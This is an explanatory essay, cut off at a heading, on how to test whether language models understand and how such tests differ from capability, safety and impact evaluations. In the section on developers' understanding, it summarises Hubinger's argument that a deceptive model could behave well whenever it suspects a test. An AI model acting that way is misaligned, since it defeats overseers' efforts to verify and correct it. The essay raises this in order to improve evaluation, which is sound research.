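# Testing whether language models understand, and how such tests differ from capability, safety and impact evaluations

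## What would a test of understanding have to measure?

An understanding test measures whether a system grasps how the parts of a subject depend on each other, not only whether it answers correctly. In recent years the systems tested have mostly been language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a system with many adjustable numerical weights, that developers train to predict text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training, pretraining and posttraining. During pretraining, an algorithm runs through text and code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. During posttraining, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on answers that people have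 ranked, so that it follows instructions rather than just completing text. Many models now also take in images or video.

Much of what researchers know about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare systems. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that soon after Google released BERT in 2018, models scored close to 100% on the standard tests of reading and language. Newer models then did the same on the harder tests that replaced them, and in 2025 models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Keller and Eisenmann consider this progress a step change in ability, but add that people still dispute what it reveals about the models' underlying cognition.

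The dispute is possible because nobody can observe understanding directly. Psychologists use the term "construct" for a trait they have to infer from behaviour, such as reasoning ability. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its makers say it measures. A high score might come from understanding or from pattern matching, which means producing answers from surface regularities in text or images without representing what the text or images are about. To tell these apart, a tester needs some view of what understanding is, and there are several.

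### Which system, and understanding of what

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, put all such questions in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. Researchers have to specify both S and T before they can test for understanding.

S can stand for several kinds of system. A base system is a whole class, such as language models of one architecture. A trained system is a particular model with its weights frozen, which is what leaderboards usually rank. An embedded system is a trained model that has outside help while it works, such as a search engine, a knowledge base, or a person who prompts it to reason in steps. In a distributed system, any understanding belongs to the ensemble, so the question might be whether the model and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems. Chen and colleagues give a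 human parallel for each level, in the same order: whether human beings understand language, whether the graduates of a certain institute understand English, whether such graduates understand first-order logic when they have pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

The levels matter because evidence about one level does not carry over to the next. A failure by one trained model is weak evidence about the whole class, and a success under step-by-step human prompting may be due to the model and the human together. Some commercial products also send each query to one of several underlying models under a single name, so the tester may not know which S was tested.

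T needs the same care. "Language" may refer to word meanings or English syntax, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Understanding a programming language may also differ in kind from understanding a person.

Philosophers mostly start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, and that understanding comes in degrees. The philosopher James Woodward made the metaphor of "seeing" testable. On his view, as Chen and colleagues report it, seeing how something fits together means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Someone who understands a system can tell whether and how a change in one part would change the others.

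### What a system has inside, and what it can do

On a model-based account, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. Researchers who hold this view often look for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides behaviour. A world model of an epidemic, for instance, would preserve the spatial and causal relations among people who might infect each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a model-based account with three tiers. At the first tier, a language model forms concepts that unite the various appearances of one thing. At the second, it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change. At the third, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds one compact procedure that connects them.

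On a model-based account, the most direct evidence of understanding comes from examining the system's internals, and a test score supports only an inference about them. But nobody has settled which internal properties matter, and a system might have such a property without using it. Most people would hesitate to say that someone who regularly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if researchers found information corresponding to the law in that person's brain.

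That hesitation is one reason for ability-based accounts, which hold that understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Chen and colleagues name several precedents, including Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, behaviourism in psychology, and Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation. Philosophers disagree about whether the tasks that count are making predictions, solving problems or answering what-if questions. On any of these versions, success at the right tasks is direct evidence of understanding, because understanding is the ability to succeed at them. But an ability always covers more cases than the finite set of answers a tester has seen. Scores also lose their value as evidence once developers optimise for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

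Either account can include a further requirement about causal history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". A tester can learn which images get this label by looking inside the classifier or trying it on many pictures. But the label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Someone who insists on this requirement will look for evidence in the record of how the system was developed, and exam results cannot replace that evidence.

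Conscious experience is another possible requirement. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter knows the word but has not had the experience. No account of experience, or of how to measure it, is widely accepted, so people who set this requirement for machines cannot yet name a test result that would satisfy them.

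### A table and a formula

Two imaginary systems show how much the choice of account matters. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for a limited set of times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula ignores air resistance, so it somewhat overestimates how far real objects fall, while LOOK-UP's observed distances include the effect of air. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

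Chen and colleagues then imagine two scientists who accept all of these facts. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the assessment is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and favours EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances arise. Running the same assessment again could not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the scores and differ on how scores relate to understanding.

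On a model-based account, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has only pairs of numbers. The seven-point gap in the scores is then misleading, because it favours LOOK-UP.

An ability-based account can favour either system, depending on the test items. If the ability in question is to do well on this assessment, LOOK-UP has more of it. On new cases, the order reverses. For 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Woodward's what-if questions widen the gap. If the fall lasted twice as long, the object would drop four times as far, because the formula squares the time. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, it would drop 3.2 metres in two seconds instead of 19.6. EQUATION can give that answer if g is a variable rather than a number its programmer fixed,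 while LOOK-UP would need a new table. But EQUATION can't calculate how far the object would fall if the air were twice as dense, because its formula doesn't include air. A tester might therefore credit it only with understanding how things fall in a vacuum.

The results are more mixed if understanding requires a causal history. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it to actual falling objects, including the effects of air, but only to a narrow target, and it would be generous to say that LOOK-UP understands gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, though its form and successes suggest that real measurements shaped it at some point. The requirement of experience doesn't settle whether either one understands.

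Chen and colleagues observe that researchers rarely treat a test score as the ability itself. They use a finite set of problems to conclude that a model can or cannot reason in general, and they write items unlike anything in the training data to see whether success carries over. Examiners reason about people in much the same way. A high mark on the bar exam is evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who earn high marks tend to have experience and abilities that the exam only partly tests. A language model can earn the same mark without ever having dealt with a client, so the same inference may fail.

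### The Chinese Room

Some philosophers and linguists hold that no text-based test could show understanding, however good its items. The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story leaves this unstated. Schank's program could answer questions of the same sort, and its supporters claimed that the machine literally understood the story.

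Searle replied with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer that runs the same program has nothing the man lacks, so it understands no Chinese either. In Searle's terms, the man has syntax (rules for handling symbols by shape) but no semantics (a grasp of what the symbols are about).

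The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this into two premises. The first is that if the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that the right program is not enough.

Much of the criticism concerns what the man's ignorance proves. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the data and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Ned Block and David Cole object that a man who had memorised the rules might house two minds, one of which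 knows only English. Cole points out that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. These replies show that the man's failure to understand does not settle whether the room understands, though they do not prove that it does. The argument therefore depends heavily on the intuition that a man and some paper could not amount to a second mind.

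Other critics accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but argue that a different kind of machine would. In the robot reply, the computer sits in a body with a camera and motors. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach the man inside as more meaningless symbols. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes connected in the same way as the neurons. He holds that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy the form of the brain's activity without its causal powers.

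Searle's critics also reply that we know other people understand only from their behaviour, so a machine that behaves as well deserves the same credit. Searle responds that the question is what we attribute to people when we credit them with understanding, not how we know they have it. Chen and colleagues drew the same distinction decades later between Dr Decode, who treats behaviour as evidence of understanding, and Dr Benchmark, who treats it as what understanding consists of.

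Searle gives behaviour some weight. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he writes, it would be rational and even "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as nobody knew more about it. It would stop being rational once we knew that a formal program produced the behaviour. We already know this about language models, so on his view no test score can count as evidence that they understand. A test would have to prove that a machine's physical processes have causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle calls it an empirical question whether anything other than a brain has these powers, comparable to asking whether a chemistry without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He does not say which powers to look for, so an experimenter has little to test.

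### Form without meaning

Searle's argument concerns a program at work, whereas Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), consider how a language model learns. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation M between form and something outside language. M contains pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. They argue that a system that learns from text alone sees expressions but never intents, so it cannot learn the pairing, however much text it receives. Stevan Harnad had raised this difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. He illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more characters. *Agentic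 Large Language Models* (2026) retells this illustration and describes the field as still deeply divided on the matter.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send, which A takes as a meaningful reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

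Unlike Searle, who grants that the room gives perfect answers, Bender and Koller predict that a system with access to form alone "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so experiments can partly test their position. In 2019 they gave the bear attack scenario to OpenAI's GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner report that language models now converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests.

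Those successes do not refute the prediction, because Bender and Koller limit it to systems trained only to predict strings. They accept that other data could supply at least some grounding, such as photographs paired with text, records of whether a dialogue succeeded, and, if the learner can interpret them, the unit tests in program code, which specify inputs and outputs. Current chatbots also learn from human rankings of their answers, and many learn from images, so the argument, taken strictly, no longer covers most of the systems that people want to test.

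Bender and Koller describe results that would count as evidence of understanding in a pure text learner. In one test, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asked how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. They expect the model to fail both tests because the training data lack the link that the task requires, so success would be evidence against their view.

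Their opponents have mostly disputed the premise that text lacks the link. Millière and Buckner describe one group that draws on Saul Kripke's and Hilary Putnam's theories of reference, in which a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to that person. This is how people can refer to Napoleon while knowing almost nothing about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, provided that the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. The main weakness of this argument is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a model doesn't need the intention because it is designed to reproduce past usage, and others drop the requirement. If they are right, the evidence that a model's words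 refer comes from the origin of those words, and a test score adds little.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine", for example, have meaning although there is no clear object to point to. People use concepts when they write, so their text contains rich evidence of these roles, and a model could learn them from it. On this view, a verbal test can provide good evidence of understanding if it checks whether the model draws the inferences that belong to a concept and avoids those that do not. Critics doubt that statistical associations amount to inferential roles. An old objection to the theory is that if meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, a change anywhere threatens to change every meaning in it.

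Keller and Eisenmann answer a cruder argument, that a system trained merely to predict the next word cannot have anything as complex as cognition. They note that evolution's objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet produced territorial defence and social bonds. The point is sound, but it does little to answer Bender and Koller, whose criticism is about what the data contain, not how simple the objective is.

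### Naming the evidence in advance

In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott asks what each side must accept when a model passes a comprehension test. One position, which he calls axiomatic rejection, holds that language models do not understand because they lack something necessary for understanding. Anyone who holds it has to treat a model's success as proof that the test was bad, and may have to discard tests that psychologists readily accept for people. Bender and Koller come close to this when they discuss translation. They write that if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as accurately as one trained on paired translations, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

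The opposite position, the duck test, holds that a system that behaves as if it understands probably does. People who hold this view have to accept that a model probably understands if it passes test after test, including tests of whether it can track other people's beliefs. They also have to say how many tests are enough and what score counts as a pass, and Trott suspects that many of the answers will look arbitrary. He still leans towards the duck test, provided that theories of understanding guide the choice of tasks. He asks both sides to state beforehand what would count as evidence. He finds Searle frustrating on this point and credits Bender and Koller with giving examples of what would satisfy them.

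Woodward's what-if questions come closest to a test that several of these parties could accept. On an ability-based account, answering them well can constitute understanding. On a model-based account, good answers are evidence of understanding. They are better evidence than a score on familiar items, because a table of stored cases has no entry for a case that nobody recorded. Bender and Koller would want at least some of the questions to be about things outside the text, such as the dogs in a photograph. Searle would disregard the answers and ask what the machine was made of.

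## How do tests of understanding differ from capability, safety and impact evaluations?

Most evaluations of AI systems aim to measure something other than understanding. A capability evaluation tests what tasks a system can complete and how well. A safety evaluation tests whether a system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. A societal-impact evaluation studies what happens to people or institutions when a system is in use.

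Evaluators with different aims can use the same test items. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a researcher who asks a model to multiply 1,000 pairs of three-digit integers. A company that only needs correct multiplication needs to know only the percentage of correct answers. The researcher wants to measure a construct, the ability to do mathematics, and has to infer it from that percentage. The inference can be wrong in either direction, since a model might find the answers without having the ability, or have the ability but make mistakes because of something else in the task.

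The usual names do not reliably distinguish these kinds of evaluation. Burden, Tešić and colleagues observe in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) that developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while companies that buy AI use the term for tests of whether a system can automate a task. The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

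### Six paradigms

Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers on evaluating AI. For each, they recorded what the evaluators measured, where the tasks came from, how the results were summarised, who ran the evaluation and why. They sorted the papers into six paradigms, or groups of studies with similar aims, methods and assumptions.

Benchmarking accounts for 57% of the papers. Researchers give every system the same items, usually check the answers against an objective key, and report an average score to rank the systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a typical example.

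Two of the paradigms are mainly about safety. The first, with 10% of the papers, is "evals". Burden and colleagues use this word only for tests of harmful behaviour, though many people use it for any evaluation. A common method is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Red-teamers care more about the worst case than the average. Any flaw they find is concrete enough for developers to work on, but finding none does not show that the system is safe. The second, with 7.9%, is TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which grew out of formal methods for checking software. Its practitioners define a property exactly and try to guarantee a limit on how badly a system can behave. This requires knowing how the system works, so they have applied TEVV more to self-driving cars and similar machines than to language models.

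Real-world impact is the smallest paradigm, with four papers (3.2%). Researchers borrow the controlled trial from medicine and the social sciences and treat help from an AI system as the intervention. One of the four studies looked at how helpful people found language models for working on mathematics. These trials are slow, so a newer model may be released before the results are published.

In construct-oriented work (12%), researchers use a system's answers to estimate an underlying trait. They often fit a function that links the trait to performance, such as one that describes how success falls as items get harder. Such an estimate can generalize to new items better than a raw score does. But the traits usually come from theories of human psychology, which may not apply to machines.

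Exploratory work (14%) starts with a hypothesis, often prompted by an anecdote about a system's odd behaviour. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, for example, asked whether a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" also learns that B is A. Researchers design a few tasks to isolate the behaviour and rule out other explanations. Each study is so narrow that the results are hard to combine into a general picture of a system.

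The shares add up to about 104% because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. They are also not estimates for the whole field, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety and warn that benchmarking may still be overrepresented. The gap between exploratory and construct-oriented work is only three papers.

### Where understanding tests belong

Tests of understanding fall mostly under the construct-oriented and exploratory paradigms. A psychologist with a theory of causal reasoning might write items of graded difficulty and estimate how much of the ability a model has. Someone who has noticed a model confuse a cause with its effect might write a dozen items to find out why. Burden and colleagues say that exploratory work differs from benchmarking chiefly in aiming to understand a system's cognitive processes. Exploratory researchers use scores only as evidence for or against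 a hypothesis.

Construct-oriented researchers test for understanding, but they also measure traits that have nothing to do with it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the mathematics of ability testing to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. One item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a system that is too cautious or too fond of risk will choose badly even if it can do the arithmetic.

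Some tests with "understanding" in their names belong under benchmarking. The best known is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which scores models so they can be compared. Its makers hoped to measure understanding, but whether they succeeded is a question of construct validity.

The largest mismatch is that the survey by Burden and colleagues covers only evaluations of behaviour, and so excludes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. On a model-based account of understanding, interpretability provides the most direct evidence.

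### The four kinds compared

The table sets out how the four kinds typically differ. Individual studies often mix them.

| | Capability | Safety | Societal impact | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Rank systems, or decide whether one can do a job | Find and limit harm | Learn how use of a system affects people and institutions | Find out whether a system grasps how the parts of a subject depend on each other |
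| **What evaluators measure** | Success on tasks | Harmful outputs or actions | Changes in people's work, choices or welfare | A construct, inferred from patterns of answers |
| **How they choose items** | Tasks that resemble the intended work, or a standard set | Listed risks, and attempts to break safeguards | Real users in real or realistic settings | Cases in which understanding and a cheaper method give different answers |
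| **How they summarise results** | Average score | Worst case, or rate of failure | Difference between people with and without the system | Success under each condition, with an analysis of errors |
| **Who usually runs them** | Researchers, developers and buyers | Developers, security specialists and governments | Social scientists and other outside researchers | AI researchers and cognitive scientists |
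| **What a good result supports** | The system can do tasks like these | Evaluators did not find the harms they looked for | The system had this effect on these people in this setting | The system will probably cope with changes to the subject that nobody tested |

A safety evaluation, unlike a capability evaluation, requires a judgement about what counts as harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, therefore call safety benchmarks normative and traditional benchmarks descriptive. OpenAI's GPT-5 is far more capable than its GPT-2, but it may be less safe because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only risks already identified and defined, while two looked for unforeseen harms. For 166 of the 210, the main or only result was the proportion of items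 passed or failed, which doesn't measure how serious each failure would be.

Safety and impact evaluations overlap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with the model. The latter include uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. Uplift studies use the method of an impact study, but their purpose is safety when the task is planning a biological attack. CSET adds that the results depend on factors that are hard to standardise, such as the participants' expertise and how well they work together.

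The term "social impact evaluation" is ambiguous too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes effects on people and society, such as lost trust or growing inequality, from properties that evaluators can assess before anyone uses a model, such as biased outputs or the energy spent on training. It studies reports on the second group only. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, reports by a model's own developer averaged 0.77 and reports by outsiders averaged 2.64. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, directly affect the business or meet a regulatory requirement. Even perfect reports of this kind would not be impact evaluations in the sense used here, because they would not follow anyone who used the models.

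### A knife in a drawer

Suppose a household robot is in the kitchen when someone puts a knife in a drawer and closes it. Evaluators of understanding, capability, safety and impact could all be interested in what the robot does next.

A capability evaluator would ask the robot to fetch the knife, then repeat the request in many kitchens with many objects. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, it can probably fetch things in similar kitchens. But the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the robot kept track of the knife or opened the drawer nearest the stove because people tend to keep knives there.

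A safety evaluator mainly worries about who gets the knife. Red-teamers might pose as a child or claim that a parent has given permission. Suppose the robot refuses in 98% of trials where a child asks for a knife, and such requests make up one in 1,000 of those it receives in real homes. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a system fails to refuse by how common the request is, which here gives two handovers per 100,000 requests. An evaluator who wanted to follow safety engineering more closely would also weigh how badly a child could be hurt. A pass would mean the harm was rare under the conditions tested, but a trick that no red-teamer thought of might still work.

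An impact evaluator has to study the robots outside the laboratory. For example, the evaluator could place robots in a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteer households and compare the two halves after six months. The outcomes might include cuts, time spent cooking and how closely parents watch their children in the kitchen. Fewer cuts in the homes with robots would be good evidence that the robots made homes like these safer, regardless of what the robots understood.

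An understanding test would check whether the robot knows that the knife still exists and is in the drawer, which developmental psychologists call object permanence. Instead of using the drawer by the stove, the tester would have someone put the knife in a piano stool while the robot watched. In other trials, someone might carry the closed drawer to the next room, or take the knife out again in full view of the robot. A robot that keeps track of the knife should look in the piano stool, follow the drawer to the next room, and not look in the drawer after seeing the knife removed. If it also did this with unfamiliar objects and containers, the tester would have good evidence that it represents hidden objects and would expect it to cope with hiding places nobody had tried.

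A robot can do well on some of these evaluations and badly on others, in almost any combination. The robot that relies on habit passes the capability test but fails when the knife is in the piano stool. Another robot may turn its camera to the right drawer every time, which shows understanding, but fail the capability test because its gripper is too weak to open the drawer. A robot that loses track of hidden knives may do well on safety because it can't hand a child a knife that it can't find. If its developers then corrected its understanding of object permanence, its safety score could fall. A robot that passes all three laboratory tests could still do harm in homes if parents came to rely on it and stopped putting the other knives away.

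### Whether developers understand the model

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for "understanding-based" safety evaluations, which would test whether developers understand their model, rather than whether the model itself understands. In Chen and colleagues' framework, the developer is the system S and the model is the target T. They note that the framework also applies to people's understanding of machines.

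Hubinger argued that behavioural tests are a poor way to check alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. A deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. He thought that catching such a model, when it was capable and trying to avoid detection, might be harder than training one that was not deceptive. He therefore wanted developers to continue behavioural tests but also show that they knew what sort of model they had produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He admitted that nobody yet knew how developers could prove such understanding, and he did not think predicting the model's behaviour was enough.

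The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same robot. A robot that loses track of hidden knives would fail a test of object permanence, but its developers might satisfy Hubinger's evaluator if they could explain exactly why it does so. If the robot kept track of the knife and its developers had no idea how, it would pass the object permanence test, but they would not satisfy the evaluator.

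### Is understanding just broad capability?

Some researchers doubt that tests of understanding need their own category. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) defines understanding by function, so a system that succeeds on every possible benchmark understands, whatever it is like inside. According to the paper, researchers treated chess as a proxy for understanding for nearly 50 years, then replaced it with something harder. On this view, an understanding test is a capability test that machines have not yet passed. Common usage gives this view some support. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting evaluations, lists understanding object permanence as an example of a capability, alongside solving mathematical problems and creative generation.

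No evaluator can run every possible test, so each has to choose a limited number of items and decide what wrong answers mean. In practice, the two kinds of test differ in how evaluators make these choices. The objection is strongest for a system that passes everything, because on an ability-based account there would be nothing left to test.

A capability evaluation needs items that resemble the job. If 99 out of 100 households keep their knives in a drawer by the stove, then 99 out of 100 items should too, and 99% is a fair score for a robot that always looks there. A test of understanding needs the hundredth household, because there a robot that keeps track of where the knives are will look in a different place from one that follows habit. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan similarly says that researchers know how to test whether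 an algorithm predicts well but also need a way to test whether it has understood. His colleague gives the example of Kepler and Newton, whose models worked about equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas also extended to new ones.

Separate tests of understanding can be useful even if understanding is an ability. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, hold that understanding consists in being able to do certain things, but they still propose a separate benchmark for it. They would start with what-questions, such as what the charge of the electron is, which a system can answer by retrieving a fact. Next would come why-questions, which call for an explanation, and then what-if questions like Woodward's, which call for using the explanation correctly. A system could answer the what-questions and fail the others,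 so the level at which it fails provides information that a single overall score does not. The proposal is not yet a settled measure. In November 2025, as Middlebrooks reports in *Does AI understand what it produces?*, its co-author Henk de Regt was still exploring how to measure understanding in people and machines.

Tests of understanding also consider what kind of error a system makes. On a capability test, a robot that looks for the knife one drawer too far to the left loses the same point as a robot that looks in the freezer. In a test of understanding, the first error suggests that the robot remembers the right place slightly inaccurately, and the second suggests that it doesn't remember it at all. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which judges understanding by how a system answers questions, treats ridiculous answers as a sign that the system lacks understanding. *On Benchmarking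 Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends comparing people's errors with machines' to learn about both, but notes that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks with an objectively correct answer, such as proving theorems.

Correct answers need scrutiny too. A 2025 NeurIPS keynote, published as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes an experiment with puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers asked people and three leading models of the time for both the finished grid and the rule. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. Some of the other rules were wrong, and some fitted the examples but missed the intended concept. A capability score would count all of these grids as correct.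 Total scores can also hide differences between systems, so some researchers estimate a profile of each system's abilities and biases, as in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023).

A defender of the objection can consistently accept all of this and call it careful capability testing, because the reply shows a difference in method but does not prove that understanding is a separate property. Physicists have long had a similar argument. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) mentions the complaint that quantum mechanics lets people calculate effectively but gives them no conceptual understanding. Someone who finds that complaint intelligible already thinks that success is possible without understanding. Barman and colleagues would ask what the physicists are unable to do, and if the answer were "nothing", they would attribute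 the complaint to a missing feeling. This part of the dispute resembles the one between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that debates about whether AI understands often take this form.

The practical case for a separate category holds even if that question remains unsettled. An evaluator who samples only typical kitchens will give the same score to the robot that relies on habit and the robot that keeps track of the knife, and will not learn which to trust in an unusual home. Studies of construct validity can address how often this matters with real systems by checking whether understanding tests predict anything that broad capability scores do not.

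## Why can a right answer fail to show understanding?

A right answer is good evidence of understanding only if a system that did not understand would probably have got the question wrong.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. He answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to add, read, spell, tell the date and name musical notes. People suspected a hoax, but Hans could also answer when von Osten was away. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

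In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing another possibility, that the horse got the answers from whoever was asking. He compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer with how he did when nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. With numbers on cards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if not.

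Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness could not explain the failures. He also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 6% of questions correctly when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 89% when the questioner stepped into view. He wore the blinders both times, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without meaning to, and anyone who learned to make them deliberately could get Hans to give any answer they chose.

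A badly made control could easily have hidden Hans's reliance on visual signs. The first blinders that von Osten agreed to use were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked over the edge. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as though Hans needed no visual signs.

As long as the questioner knew the answer, Hans would have tapped the same number whether he could add or was reading people's movements. More correct answers would not have shown which he was doing, so Pfungst needed a question that Hans would answer differently depending on which explanation was true.

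### Contamination, approximate retrieval and shortcuts

A language model can be right for the wrong reason even without a questioner's nods to guide it. The same keynote distinguishes three ways this can happen.

A model can answer a test item from memory if its training data contains the item or a close copy, a problem called contamination. One well-known item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the model has to say what is too big. The computer scientist Hector Levesque published a version of it in 2011, and articles about AI have since cited it hundreds of times. A model trained on those articles could repeat the answer without working out what "it" refers to.

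The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for working out an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data, without the general ability being tested. Suppose a tester writes a new item, "The cello doesn't fit in the hatchback because it's too big." Even if that sentence appears nowhere in the training data, a model that has memorised the trophy question only has to replace the trophy with the cello.

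The boundary between approximate retrieval and ordinary learning is not sharp, since people also solve new problems by noticing that they resemble old ones. The important question is how quickly success fades as the items become less familiar. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, the journalist Ananya describes an experiment in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on a large set of multiplication problems. The model was nearly perfect on examples from its training but did poorly on others. Some of its final answers were right although the intermediate steps were completely wrong, which is hard to explain if the model was calculating. GPT-3 is an old model, and the models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 could not have done so by recalling the answers to multiplication problems.

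A shortcut is a feature of the test items that lets a model answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In one item, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner now has to "get it repaired". The model has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model could choose the roof from the word "repaired" alone. Hans also relied on a cue that gave away the answer, but his came from the questioner.

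### The Winograd Schema Challenge

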